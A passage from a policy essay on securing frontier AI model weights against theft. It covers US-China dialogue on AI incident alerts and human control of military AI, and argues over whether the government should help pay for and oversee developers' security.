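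Poor weight security would also make violations hard to punish. If a country's model were used in an attack, its government could blame an unknown thief, and nobody could disprove the claim. Once a developer has published a model, no agreement on monitored use can control it. A treaty would therefore have to limit both theft and the publication of models above some level of danger, so China's open-weight developers would lose part of their business.

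Inspection creates its own risk, because each country would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Inspectors might learn how a data centre is protected even if they never accessed the weights.

#### What the talks have covered

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

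Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

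These public accounts mention neither the theft of weights nor any means of checking compliance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration had tightened limits on China's access to chips that week. The promise about military decisions is a statement of intent, and neither country can currently verify that the other is keeping it.

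The alert channel is the most useful part for weight security. If a criminal group stole a model, the owner's government could warn the other government to prepare for attacks. It would be much less likely to send a warning if it suspected the other government of the theft, because the warning would reveal that the theft had been detected. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

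### Whether the state closes the gap

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The best argument for this is that the state bears far more of the harm from a theft than a developer does, and controls tools that no developer can buy.

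The state does not bear all the harm, though. In the worked example, suppose $8 billion of the $20 billion loss falls on other countries. A government that counted only its own $12 billion loss would want $358 million spent on protection, which would still close 78% of the spending gap.

One argument against state involvement is that governments also want to use the models, so their oversight would replace the developer's conflict between safety and profit with a conflict between safety and power. The officials who judge a developer's security may also want its best model quickly, on their own machines and without the developer's restrictions. They can excuse weak security at a company they need or find fault with one they dislike, and secrecy makes either hard to detect.

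The same example shows how the help could backfire. At $358 million, the risk of theft from the developer falls to 0.8%. If the government then takes its own copy and has a 5% chance of losing it, the total risk is 5.8%, higher than the 5% the developer accepted without help. The government would have to guard its copy about as well as the developer guards the original, or do without one.

Governments and developers can avoid some of the conflict. Agencies can test a model on the developer's servers. Staff who assess security can work separately from those who buy AI or use it for espionage. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps through a joint government-industry board, so that neither side dominates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, backs giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess both the models and the safeguards, according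 to ProtoThema. These evaluators could check a developer's security without wanting the model for themselves, but they would not have the agencies' intelligence or tools.

Making the state's help last is harder. Because SL5 may be five or more years away, Gekker and colleagues want partnerships that survive a change of administration. So far, presidents have used orders that a successor can cancel. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in January 2025, and his June 2026 memorandum replaced a Biden-era one. A developer that starts building a protected site in 2027 would finish it under a different president, so it has reason to ask for a long contract or a law before committing its own money.
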